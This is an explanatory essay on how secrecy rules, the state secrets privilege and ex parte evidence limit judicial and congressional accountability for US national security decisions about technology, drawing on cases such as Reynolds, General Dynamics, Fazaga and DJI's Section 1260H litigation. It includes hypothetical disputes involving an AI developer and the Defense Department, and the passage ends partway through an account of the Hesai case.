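# How Secrecy Rules Affect Accountability for National Security Decisions About Technology

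## Who can check a secret government decision, and how secrecy gets in the way

The United States government makes a national security decision about technology when it restricts, blocks or compels a private company's activity to protect the country's defense or foreign relations. Officials can refuse a license to export advanced chips, stop a foreign investor from buying an American company, bar a supplier's products from government systems, or order a company to hand over data. They often base these decisions on classified information, which an authorized official has marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The affected company may never see that information, the public will not see it, and in some cases no judge will either.

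Officials are accountable for a decision when someone else can demand their reasons, test them, and act if they are bad. Officials may have to answer to the affected party, the courts, Congress and the public. The affected party is usually a company, which knows its own business better than the government does and has the strongest motive to find a mistake. A court can cancel an unlawful decision, but only if somebody sues. Congress can hold hearings, cut budgets and rewrite statutes. Voters and the press can apply pressure, but only over decisions they know about.

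When policy is classified, the public depends on others to check it. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks lists the traditional stand-ins as Congress, the courts, executive branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Their position is weak even when no particular secret is involved. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, notes that Congress delegates broad powers in this area, that courts and Congress struggle to oversee how officials use them, and that the law seldom requires the government to explain itself.

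### How information becomes classified, and who may see it

Presidents, far more than Congress, write the rules on classification. Nuclear weapons information has its own statute, but almost everything else falls under an executive order, a directive that a president can issue or replace without a vote in Congress. The current one is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) described it as the source of the rules. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the system.)

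Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has authority to classify, which comes from the president or through a written delegation.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. (Whether this could ever cover an AI model that a private company built is a question of its own.)
- The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
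- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Most classified documents are marked because they quote or summarize material that is already classified. Anyone who writes such a document must carry the marking forward, and needs no classifying authority to do it. For example, a passage about a chip broker can become Secret because it paraphrases one Secret cable. This is called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where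 to Start*.

The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition, and it requires them to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt. But it gives outsiders no right to enforce these limits in court. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, offers an indirect route because its exemption for national security secrets covers only records properly classified under the order. A requester who is refused can sue to have a judge review whether the records were properly classified. The order's own remedies stay inside the executive branch. People who already hold the information can challenge its classification, members of the public can request a declassification review, and both can appeal to an interagency panel. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting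 there, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. The panel also declines to take up an issue while a lawsuit over it is pending, so a company already in court can expect little help from the panel.

A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must find the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need-to-know", which the executive order on classified information defines as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. This last condition can keep classified evidence from a company suing the government, even if the company's lawyer has a clearance. Suing the government is not obviously a governmental function, and the executive branch,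 the opponent in the case, decides who needs to know.

### How a company challenges an ordinary decision

People normally challenge federal agency decisions in court mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets them sue agencies for unlawful or unreasoned decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains how courts review these decisions.

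An agency that wants to make a general rule first publishes a proposal and invites comments. It must consider them, answer the significant ones, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. When it decides a single case, such as a license application, it usually does not invite public comment, but it must still be able to justify the result. A company that suffers a concrete injury can sue once the decision is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. Courts start from a strong presumption that Congress intended to allow such suits.

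The judge mainly reviews the administrative record, the documents the agency relied on, rather than holding a new trial on whether the agency was right. Title 5 of the U.S. Code directs the court to consider "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". The court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It may not supply a better justification than the agency gave. An agency loses if it ignored an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts its own evidence. This test is forgiving, and it constrains the agency in practice only if the company's lawyers can read the record, find the page that contradicts the conclusion, and show it to the judge.

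When a company wins under the APA, the court typically invalidates the decision or sends it back for the agency to reconsider, but does not award damages. The court can also put the decision on hold while the case runs. Lawyers disagree about how far a win reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts the government's argument that a court may set a rule aside only for the parties who sued, a position that Chief Justice Roberts called "fairly radical". The Supreme Court wrote in *Trump v. CASA* that it was not resolving the point. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment argues that the ruling did resolve it, and that a court may void an agency's action for everyone only where the injured plaintiff needs that for complete relief. The dispute hardly matters to a company fighting its own license denial, but it determines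 whether one exporter's win against a rule covering the whole chip industry also frees other exporters from that rule.

Besides the APA, the Constitution gives people a basis for challenging a decision. Due process is the right to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest, such as property. Congress can narrow the APA at any time, but when constitutional claims are at stake, courts interpret limits on review narrowly and require a clear statement that Congress meant to bar those claims.

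### Four ways national security law changes that path

Secrecy hinders oversight in four different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar effect of secrecy is that someone challenging a decision cannot see the evidence behind it. A chip exporter might learn that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports with both civilian and military uses, has denied a license because of diversion risk, but never see the intelligence report naming the suspect customer. A judge may still read the report *ex parte, in camera*, meaning in private and with only one side present. Courts have ruled on when this is fair, but even when it is, nobody in the room has both the knowledge and the motive to say that the report is mistaken. AI developers could face the same problem. Mullick (2026), in *Trump order sets AI security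 benchmarks*, reported that a June 2026 order provides for classified benchmarks for advanced AI models. If an agency ever restricted a model over its score on such a benchmark, the developer might have to contest a test it could not inspect.

Sometimes the law itself bars or narrows court review, whatever the evidence. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue 2026) lists several ways the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allows this. The act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking and formal hearing procedures. Its definition of "agency" excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency either, so courts can review a president's actions for constitutionality but not for abuse of discretion under the APA. Congress has gone further in other statutes, removing most export control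 decisions, such as the refusal of a license to a chip exporter, from APA review altogether.

Courts can then still conduct *ultra vires* review (Latin for "beyond the powers"), in which they decide only whether an official plainly exceeded legal authority. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited this review to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A badly reasoned decision based on weak evidence can still survive it.

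Even with full review and a full record, a court may defer, giving weight to the executive's judgment instead of judging afresh. A judge could read every page about a chip exporter's customer, have doubts, and still uphold the license denial, reasoning that officials are better placed to predict where the chips would end up. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The ruling does not cover forecasts about what a foreign military will do, which are likely to be the main point of dispute in a technology case. Donohue cautions against overstating the decision's immediate effect on national security cases, but also finds that courts have lately become less willing to defer in this area.

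Finally, the government can forbid people to speak. An AI developer that receives a demand for user data along with a nondisclosure order, a legal command not to reveal the demand or its contents, cannot warn its users or rally public support. In a lawsuit, the agreement that cleared counsel sign lets them read the secret report but bars them from asking the client's engineers whether it makes technical sense. Restrictions on speech can also keep information from Congress. Wakeman (2026) reported in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* that a November 2026 executive order requires government contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

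Lawyers with security clearances can help a company deal with hidden evidence, but not if the statute bars the suit. Restoring review under the Administrative Procedure Act helps little if the judge then defers to the government on every contested fact. Even a company with an excellent case on all three issues can be unable to tell a congressional committee about it.

National security agencies are still subject to the law. Donohue finds hundreds of cases involving the APA, on matters from tariffs to asset freezes, and agencies lost many of them. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that the government's process for contesting placement on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government changed the process.

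### The argument for secrecy and the argument against it

The government has a serious case for secrecy, beginning with the need to protect sources. A report that a warehouse is reselling restricted chips may come from one employee there, or from a phone that the owner believes is secure. If the government shows the report to the exporter, the employee may be killed or either source may go silent within a week, and the government would lose whatever it would have learned from that source later. The Supreme Court made this point in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), referring to "intelligence services whose reports are not and ought not to be published".

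Blacking out the sensitive lines does not fully protect a secret. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes the "mosaic theory", which holds that harmless fragments can combine to reveal one. A shipping date, a city and the name of a freight company might each mean nothing alone but together identify an informant. The executive order likewise lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. A judge who sees only one case is poorly placed to know which fragments an adversary already has. This is the strongest form of the argument that judges lack expertise, because it depends on information they don't have rather than on their intelligence.

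Speed also matters, because foreign buyers could stockpile chips while BIS waited months for comments on a proposed restriction. The APA already allows for this in ordinary cases by letting agencies skip the comment period for good cause.

These are good reasons, but the government sometimes uses them to justify more than they support. Protecting a source is a much stronger reason to keep a report from the exporter than from a judge. The need for speed justifies acting before hearing from the company, but it isn't a reason not to hear from it later. Judges' lack of expertise supports some deference to the government, but has no bearing on whether a company may talk to Congress.

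The main argument against relying on secret evidence is that untested evidence is more often wrong and easier to abuse. Intelligence reports can confuse companies with similar names, rely on informants with grudges, and go out of date. The subject of a report is the person most likely to spot these errors, but does not get to see it. Officials also have less reason to be careful when they know that no opponent will read their file, and an official who wants to punish a company for some other reason can more easily hide that motive. The Supreme Court acknowledged the danger in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), warning even as it sided with the government that abandoning judicial control over secrecy claims "would lead to intolerable abuses".

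*Reynolds* shows how hard it is to establish whether such abuse has occurred. The case arose from a military plane crash that killed three civilians. The Air Force refused to give the accident report to their widows or to any judge. Years later, the daughter of one of the dead found the declassified report online. She and other plaintiffs sued, alleging that it contained nothing about secret equipment and that the government had deceived the Court. As Elsea and Liu recount, a federal court dismissed the suit, partly because the report might reasonably have revealed something about Air Force engineering.

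Nobody outside the government can say how often secret evidence is wrong, because the errors are secret too. Even basic figures on how much the government classifies are out of date. ISOO's parent agency has published no government-wide count of classification decisions for any year after 2017 because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the figures agencies supplied were too poor and inconsistent to use.

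## The state secrets privilege: how evidence, and sometimes a whole lawsuit, disappears

The state secrets privilege is the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Judges developed it case by case, without a statute from Congress. It matters most in civil suits, such as those over contracts, patents and injuries. Criminal cases have their own statute, the Classified Information Procedures Act. The government has to claim the privilege in each lawsuit, and a judge has to accept the claim, even if the evidence is already classified.

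### The crash behind the modern rules

The rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment with four civilian observers aboard. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilians. The civilians' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew members' statements to investigators.

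The head of the Air Force formally claimed the privilege, saying the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer offered to let the widows question the three survivors instead, about anything that was not classified. The trial judge ordered the government to show the court the documents so that the court could decide whether they were privileged. When the government declined, the judge treated negligence as established and awarded damages. Sixty years after the crash, the ABA Journal put the awards at about $500,000 per widow in then-current dollars. An appeals court agreed with the trial judge, but the Supreme Court reversed without any judge having read the report.

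### From the formal claim to the judge's decision

*Reynolds* requires the head of the department that controls the information to claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. This is supposed to stop government lawyers from claiming it whenever a document is awkward, but the requirement is easy to meet because a signed declaration is enough. Courts have even excused the lack of a formal claim. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the inventor of a cryptographic device sued the government for patent infringement, and the court protected the documents although the director of the National Security Agency had never formally asserted the privilege.

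Only the government can claim the privilege or give it up. If two private companies sue each other and secrets are at stake, the government has to step into the case to claim it. Elsea and Liu note that some contractors seem to have tried to invoke the privilege on their own. The government can raise it at any time, even before the parties begin exchanging evidence.

The government must then convince the judge that there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. The judge does not weigh this danger against the other side's need for the evidence, which affects only how closely the judge examines the government's claim. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, "even the most compelling necessity" cannot overcome the claim.

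Judges deciding how closely to examine a secrecy claim must also decide whether to read the documents at all. In *Reynolds*, the Court told judges not to insist on reading them, even alone in chambers, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Court doubted that the widows needed the documents because they had turned down the chance to question the survivors. Where the need is greater, judges have sometimes read the evidence, as federal appeals judges did in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Bush* (2007), a surveillance case that depended on a single sealed document. Judges can also rely on officials' declarations, some of them classified, describing the harm that disclosure would do.

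A judge who sees only an official's description cannot tell whether the description is accurate. The *Reynolds* accident report became public decades later and, according to the ABA Journal, contained no secrets but did contain information indicating negligence. The families asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to reopen the case, and the Court refused. Their fraud suit in the lower courts failed in 2004 and again in 2005, when an appeals court found an "obviously reasonable truthful interpretation" of what the Air Force had told the courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

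These rulings do not show that the original claim was justified, because the later courts were deciding whether the Air Force had committed fraud, which is much harder to prove than a mistake. Officials could have sincerely but wrongly believed that the report was dangerous and still have deprived the widows of their best evidence.

### What happens to the lawsuit

When a judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence. In the mildest outcome, the case goes on without it. The Supreme Court sent *Reynolds* back on that basis, reasoning that the widows could probably show what caused the crash without touching on the electronic equipment. Judges can also try to black out only the secret parts of a document, although some doubt that they can do this safely because of the mosaic problem.

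Often, though, one side cannot do without the missing evidence. Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which courts dismiss the whole case:

- The plaintiff cannot make a *prima facie* case, meaning one with enough evidence to win if nobody answers it. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), people suing over alleged interception of their communications could not show without privileged evidence that the National Security Agency had intercepted anything.
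- The defendant cannot present a valid defense. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant claimed that the FBI had rejected him because of his father's politics. The FBI replied that its real reason was lawful but secret. The judges read the explanation privately, believed it, and ended the case.
- The secrets are so central that any attempt to litigate would risk exposing them. *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), a covert CIA officer's race discrimination suit, ended this way because it would have revolved around how the agency works.

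The second situation is the hardest on challengers, because they can lose even with enough public evidence to support their claim. In a criminal case, by contrast, the government must drop the prosecution if it withholds secret evidence that the accused needs. The widows in *Reynolds* asked for a similar rule in civil suits. The Court refused, reasoning that the government in a civil suit is a defendant that has agreed to be sued only on limited terms.

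These rules also affect technology companies. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government defeated a patent and copyright suit over identification software by invoking the privilege.

### Contracts too secret to sue over

An older rule can stop a lawsuit before anyone argues over a particular document. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who claimed to have spied on the Confederacy sued for unpaid wages of $200 a month, allegedly promised by President Lincoln. The Supreme Court accepted that the claim might be valid but dismissed it because a trial would inevitably reveal confidential matters. The Court applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

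Under *Reynolds*, a court excludes privileged evidence, which may or may not end the lawsuit, whereas the Totten bar requires dismissal even if the plaintiff already has all the proof. The parties in *FBI v. Fazaga*, a surveillance case, dispute the bar's scope. The plaintiffs argued that it covers only government contracts, but the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, filed in December 2025, points out that the Court in *Tenet* had refused to treat it as merely a contract rule.

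### A stealth aircraft and $1.35 billion

For technology contractors, the most important application of *Totten* is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers, at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule and spending $120 million to $150 million a month. They proposed that the government reimburse their costs instead of paying the fixed price, and offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss. The Navy terminated the contract for default in January 1991.

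The companies had by then spent $3.88 billion, and the Navy had paid them $2.68 billion. The Navy demanded about $1.35 billion of that back, for work it had never accepted. The companies sued, arguing that the government had caused their failure by not sharing its extensive knowledge of how to build stealth aircraft, gained from two Air Force programs, the B-2 and the F-117A. Federal contract law recognizes this defense when the government withholds "superior knowledge" that is vital to the job and hard to find elsewhere.

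To prove this, the companies had to find out what the government knew. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to secret information about the two Air Force programs, and four of them could see the most sensitive parts. The Air Force then invoked the privilege over everything the team had not been allowed to see. In 1993 a former Navy official disclosed military secrets while answering lawyers' questions under oath. Copies of the supposedly unclassified transcript circulated for about a month before security officials noticed. After a second leak that July, the trial court stopped all further inquiry into superior knowledge. It considered each side's available evidence persuasive but thought any ruling made with so many facts hidden "would be a sham".

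The lower courts eventually let the Navy's claim proceed without the defense. The companies lost and, according to AJOT, could have had to repay $3 billion including interest. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that result. It found that enforcing one side's claim while secrecy blocked the other side's answer was unfair, so it ruled for neither. When a court cannot try a contractor's plausible defense without exposing secrets, it leaves the parties where they were on the day they sued.

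The Court explained that it meant who held the money and property, not who was in default according to the Navy. The companies therefore kept the disputed $1.35 billion but could not recover the $1.2 billion they had spent beyond the Navy's payments, a sum the trial court had awarded them in 1996 before an appeals court reversed the award. The justices called this outcome "rough, very rough, equity".

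The dispute continued even after that, because the Court left open whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge. The two sides settled in 2014. The Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation* reports five trials and three appeals over 23 years. The companies gave the Navy $400 million in aircraft and services, and the government paid nothing.

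The decision stops the government from pursuing its claim when secrecy has taken away the contractor's defense. But it leaves the money with whoever already has it, regardless of who broke the contract. The Court suggested that future contractors plan for this, for example by negotiating when the government pays and how much. It also called the rule an "option of last resort", for cases where both sides have enough evidence to go to trial but too many facts remain hidden for a reliable judgment.

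### Public facts that remain secret, and defenses nobody tests

Leaks and news reports do not necessarily defeat the privilege. Abu Zubaydah, a detainee at Guantanamo Bay, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at an alleged CIA prison in Poland. An appeals court ruled that a judge should privately review the material he sought. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court reversed and ordered the case dismissed. According to Elsea and Liu's summary of the holding, a court cannot rule that the privilege does not cover apparently public information when the United States has never officially confirmed or denied it.

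In *The Chamber of Secrets*, the law professor Ann Murphy argues that after *Zubaydah*, courts look no further once the executive claims the privilege. This seems to overstate the law. The justices kept the burden on the government, and lower courts still argue about how much proof to demand. But the decision does weaken challengers' common strategy of building a case from investigative journalism.

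The argument over proof has gone furthest in *Fazaga*. In 2006 and 2007 a paid FBI informant, Craig Monteilh, gathered information among Muslims in Southern California. Three men sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had targeted them only because of their religion. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over whom the FBI had investigated and why, what it had learned, and its sources and methods. In 2012 a district judge dismissed nearly all of the claims after reading classified declarations but not the underlying evidence.

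The first appeal was about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires judges to review certain surveillance material in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), partly because FISA does not mention the privilege. Elsea and Liu think the same reasoning would likely apply to other statutes on giving classified evidence to judges, including the one on supply-chain exclusion. If so, judges may still not see secret evidence that a statute allows them to review.

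The Ninth Circuit ruled on the case again in December 2024. Judge Berzon (2024), in *Reversal of State-Secrets Dismissal*, agreed that the information was privileged but would not dismiss the case merely because the FBI needed secrets to defend itself. A judge would first have to examine the secret evidence in private and find that the FBI would win because of it.

The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* called it a contradiction for a judge to decide who wins by using evidence that the privilege has removed from the case. The department added that even private review risks disclosure, which is why *Reynolds* discourages it. The plaintiffs relied on *Molerio*, where the judges read and believed the FBI's explanation before ending the suit. The department replied that those judges had learned the truth while checking the privilege claim and held no extra proceeding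 on the merits.

Under the government's approach, a secret defense can end a strong claim even if the defense is weak. The Ninth Circuit's approach also has a drawback, because a judge decides the central question after hearing from only one side. The plaintiff would still be better off under the Ninth Circuit's approach, since the alternative is certain dismissal.

The Supreme Court has not chosen between the Ninth Circuit's test and the government's, though the Ninth Circuit's is no longer binding. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026), a short order of April 6, 2026, vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back to the district court to reconsider "in light of recent factual developments". In 2025 Monteilh had disowned much of his earlier account and described the lawsuit as his revenge on the FBI. The plaintiffs told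 the Court they saw no reason to believe this new version. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) explains that the government had asked for a decision on the legal question but said it would accept a remand instead, which it got.

### A claim against the judge's own questions

In March 2025 the government put the privilege to a less familiar use, withholding information from a judge who was checking whether officials had obeyed his order. Judge James Boasberg had ordered the administration not to transfer groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, and then demanded details of the deportation flights. The administration refused to provide any more information in its *Notice Invoking State Secrets Privilege*, filed in *J.G.G. v. Trump* with signed declarations from the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security. The filing, as quoted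 in WFIN's *Trump DOJ invokes state secrets in Tren de Aragua deportation case*, claimed that disclosure would do significant harm "even ex parte and in camera".

Ashley Deeks told NPR (2025) that the state secrets claim was noteworthy because it was made in response to a request from the judge rather than from opposing lawyers. If a court ordered the Defense Department to stop using an AI model, the department might similarly claim that its compliance was a secret.

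But the privilege could not hide everything in *J.G.G.* In a March 2025 filing for the migrants, the ACLU of D.C. (2025) noted that the government did not contest that, after the judge's written order, the planes had landed abroad and the passengers had got off. The plaintiffs argued that these facts alone proved a violation. The dispute is now over whether Boasberg may investigate officials for contempt of court. A three-judge panel told him to stop in April 2026. The full appeals court heard the dispute on September 29 and often sounded skeptical of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026).

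### How often the claim succeeds

No reliable current figure seems to exist for how often courts accept claims of the privilege. The Department of Justice called state secrets cases "generally uncommon" in its December 2025 brief in *Fazaga* but gave no number. OPB (2025) reports that judges often defer to the government's claims but sometimes ask to see the evidence or reject the claim.

Even a good count of state secrets claims would need careful interpretation, because a court's accepting a claim over one document in a case that continues is very different from ending a lawsuit. The government also chooses when to make the claim, and some people who expect it to do so probably never sue.

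### An AI developer sues over a broken promise

Suppose an AI developer licenses a model to the Defense Department for use on a classified network. The contract forbids using the model to choose targets without human approval. The developer comes to believe a military unit has done that, and sues for breach of contract.

The first obstacle is the Totten bar. If the department has publicly acknowledged the contract, the suit can probably begin. But if the customer were an intelligence agency whose use of the model was itself secret, a court might dismiss the suit immediately.

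Next, the Secretary of Defense signs a declaration claiming the privilege over the system's logs and the unit's orders. A judge would very likely find a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, since the logs would show how the military picks targets. Because the developer has a strong need for the logs, it could press the judge to read them privately, but only to decide whether they are privileged. If they are, the developer cannot use them and loses unless it has other evidence. A newspaper story about the operation is a poor substitute after *Zubaydah*.

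The suit would have a better chance if a general had admitted the practice at a press conference, because the developer could then make a *prima facie* case from public evidence. The department might respond that secret records show a human approving every target. In *Fazaga*, the Supreme Court left open whether a judge must check such records before dismissing a suit.

Now suppose the developer cuts off access instead of suing, and the department demands a refund of $200 million. The developer answers that the department broke the contract first, but needs the secret logs to prove it. Under *General Dynamics*, the developer has a good argument that the court should help neither side, which would let the developer keep the money. The argument could fail, because that case involved a different defense and the Court left room to refine the rule.

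The developer's position therefore depends heavily on what it controls when the dispute starts. A developer that has already been paid and runs the model on its own servers loses little if the court leaves everything in place, but if the department holds a working copy, the disputed use can continue. A developer would be wise to ask for early payment and for usage reports that it can show to a court. A use restriction may be close to unenforceable if only classified logs can prove a violation.

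### An injured person sues the developer

Suppose a missile destroys a house abroad during a secret operation, and a survivor sues the developer in an American court, claiming that its model mistook the house for a military site. The government is not a party to this suit, and the developer cannot claim the privilege itself, so the government has to intervene to claim it.

If it does, the survivor may fail at the start, because she has to show that the military used this model in this strike. Press reports will not prove this if officials have neither confirmed nor denied it. Even if officials have confirmed it and public tests show that the model often misidentifies buildings, the developer may answer that the military had altered the model or ignored its warning. If only secret records can support that answer, the court may dismiss the case because the developer cannot present its defense.

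Courts have applied the privilege to lawsuits over conventional weapons. After Iraqi missiles struck the USS *Stark* in 1987, injured sailors and relatives of the dead sued the makers of the ship's missile defense system, claiming it was defective. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because a trial would have exposed state secrets about the system.

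The survivor in the hypothetical is in a worse position than the developer in the contract dispute. She never negotiated with anyone, so she had no chance to demand payment in advance or a right to see usage reports. If her case is dismissed, she bears the whole loss, and no court will have decided whether the model made the mistake.

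## What happens when the judge sees evidence the company cannot

When the government invokes the state secrets privilege, neither side can use the evidence. This can help the government end a lawsuit, but it would weaken the government's defense when a company is challenging a decision based on classified information. In these cases, the government often shows the evidence to the judge but not to the company, and asks the judge to rule in its favor based on that evidence.

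The agency gives the company a copy of the administrative record with the classified passages blacked out, and gives the full text only to the judge, for private review (*ex parte, in camera*). The company's lawyers write their arguments without knowing what the missing passages say, and the judge's published opinion cannot describe them.

The judge asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the decision, meaning only evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. When the evidence is a secret report, she can tell that the report exists and whether it would support the agency's conclusion if it were true, but usually not whether it is true. Suppose the report is a cable describing a visit by two of a drone maker's engineers to a military laboratory. A reasonable person could accept that as evidence of a military connection. The company might be able to prove that both engineers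 had left for a competitor a year before the visit, but nobody can ask it because the cable is secret.

### The laws that allow secret filing

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency impose sanctions, such as freezing the American property of people and companies that officials consider a foreign threat. If a sanction based on classified information is challenged in court, 50 U.S.C. 1702(c) lets officials show that information to the judge alone. Export control law has its own rule on secret filing.

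In December 2024 Congress added a similar provision for the Section 1260H list, the Defense Department's annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and they cannot receive certain Energy Department grants and loans. From June 2027 the department must also stop buying products that contain their components, according to Donohue. The June 2026 list added Alibaba and Baidu. With Tencent, which was already listed, it now covers three of China's most prominent AI companies, as Fortune (2026) reported.

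Both provisions say that officials "may" submit classified information, which leaves the choice to them. If Elsea and Liu are right that statutes like these leave the state secrets privilege intact, the government can show a judge the secrets that help its case and claim the privilege over secrets that would hurt it.

The Constitution has not stopped this practice. In *Fares v. Smith*, a sanctions case, the D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court that hears many suits against agencies, held that due process requires the government to disclose only the unclassified part of the record. The court weighed the harm to the person, which it called "dire", and the risk of error, which it called "especially high" when assets are frozen on redacted evidence, against the government's interest in secrecy. It ruled for the government because disclosure would breach the security that the executive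 branch has a duty to protect.

### A finding with only its heading left

The Defense Department first listed the Chinese drone maker DJI in October 2022, without warning. DJI petitioned for removal, but the department refused and listed it again in January 2024. DJI sued that October, and the department listed it a third time in January 2025. The appeal over that third listing, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, was decided on August 14, 2026. In the opinion, Judge Garcia (2026) described which evidence the company had and had not been able to see.

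The Secretary of Defense had classed DJI as a "military-civil fusion contributor", roughly a civilian company that helps China's defense industry. This took two findings, which the Secretary explained in a report of December 2024:

- DJI knowingly receives help from the Chinese government through science and technology programs begun by its military planning apparatus. The department blacked out part of this explanation but left the core of it. A Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies.
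- DJI contributes to the Chinese defense industrial base. The department blacked out everything in this section except the heading.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the Defense Department filed the full report with Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He upheld the listing on the unclassified record alone, without opening the full report. For the second finding, he drew support from the government's briefs and other sections of the report.

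DJI lost for reasons the Secretary may never have had, because the judge ignored evidence that the company could not answer, even though ignoring it might look fair to DJI. The appeals court reversed on this finding, citing *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) for the rule that courts may not supply an agency's reasons. Garcia asked readers to imagine that the hidden passage had nothing to do with the facts the government's lawyers were now citing, in which case the judge would have approved the decision for reasons the Secretary had never relied on.

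The appeals judges declined the government's request to read the secret report themselves and sent the question back to Friedman, who may now read it and decide whether it supports the finding. DJI's victory therefore makes it more likely that a judge will rule against it on evidence it has never seen. The appeals court said Friedman could consider giving DJI or its lawyers some form of access. One of DJI's lawyers holds a top-secret clearance, and the company has asked that he be allowed to read the evidence, its lead lawyer told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*.

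DJI did no better on the finding whose evidence it could read. The department relied on a news article saying that companies with DJI's status enjoy subsidies and tax benefits. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits is different from receiving them. The court thought the Secretary could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving them, and gave that inference "substantial deference". DJI's lawyers asserted in their brief that the company had never received help through the program, but a lawyer's assertion is not evidence. The court also rejected DJI's complaint that the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status, because nothing suggested that the Secretary had ever considered those companies.

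### Why DJI lost on due process

DJI also argued that the department should have given it notice before listing it. Due process protects only certain interests, and reputation alone is not one of them. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company must show reputational harm and either that the government has formally excluded it from some category of government contracts or that the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its line of business.

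DJI argued only that the stigma had shut it out of business. It had lost major customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But by its own account it was still the market leader, and an expert had told a congressional commission that it held 90% of the global consumer market. The court ruled that DJI's losses fell well short of shutting it out of business. DJI had also mentioned that it could no longer contract with the Defense Department, but the court treated that point as forfeited because DJI had not built an argument on it.

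Friedman had rejected the due process claim on broader grounds. According to the law firm White & Case, he reasoned that DJI could still operate and that its petition for removal had given it a chance to respond. On that view, due process is satisfied if the department listens to a company after listing it. The appeals court did not need to decide whether that was right in DJI's case, but it had to address the question four days later.

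### What Hesai won

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars navigate. The department listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That October the department removed Hesai from the list and relisted it the same day, citing new grounds and new evidence. Hesai's lawyer told Todd that his team was "briefly elated, and then crushed".

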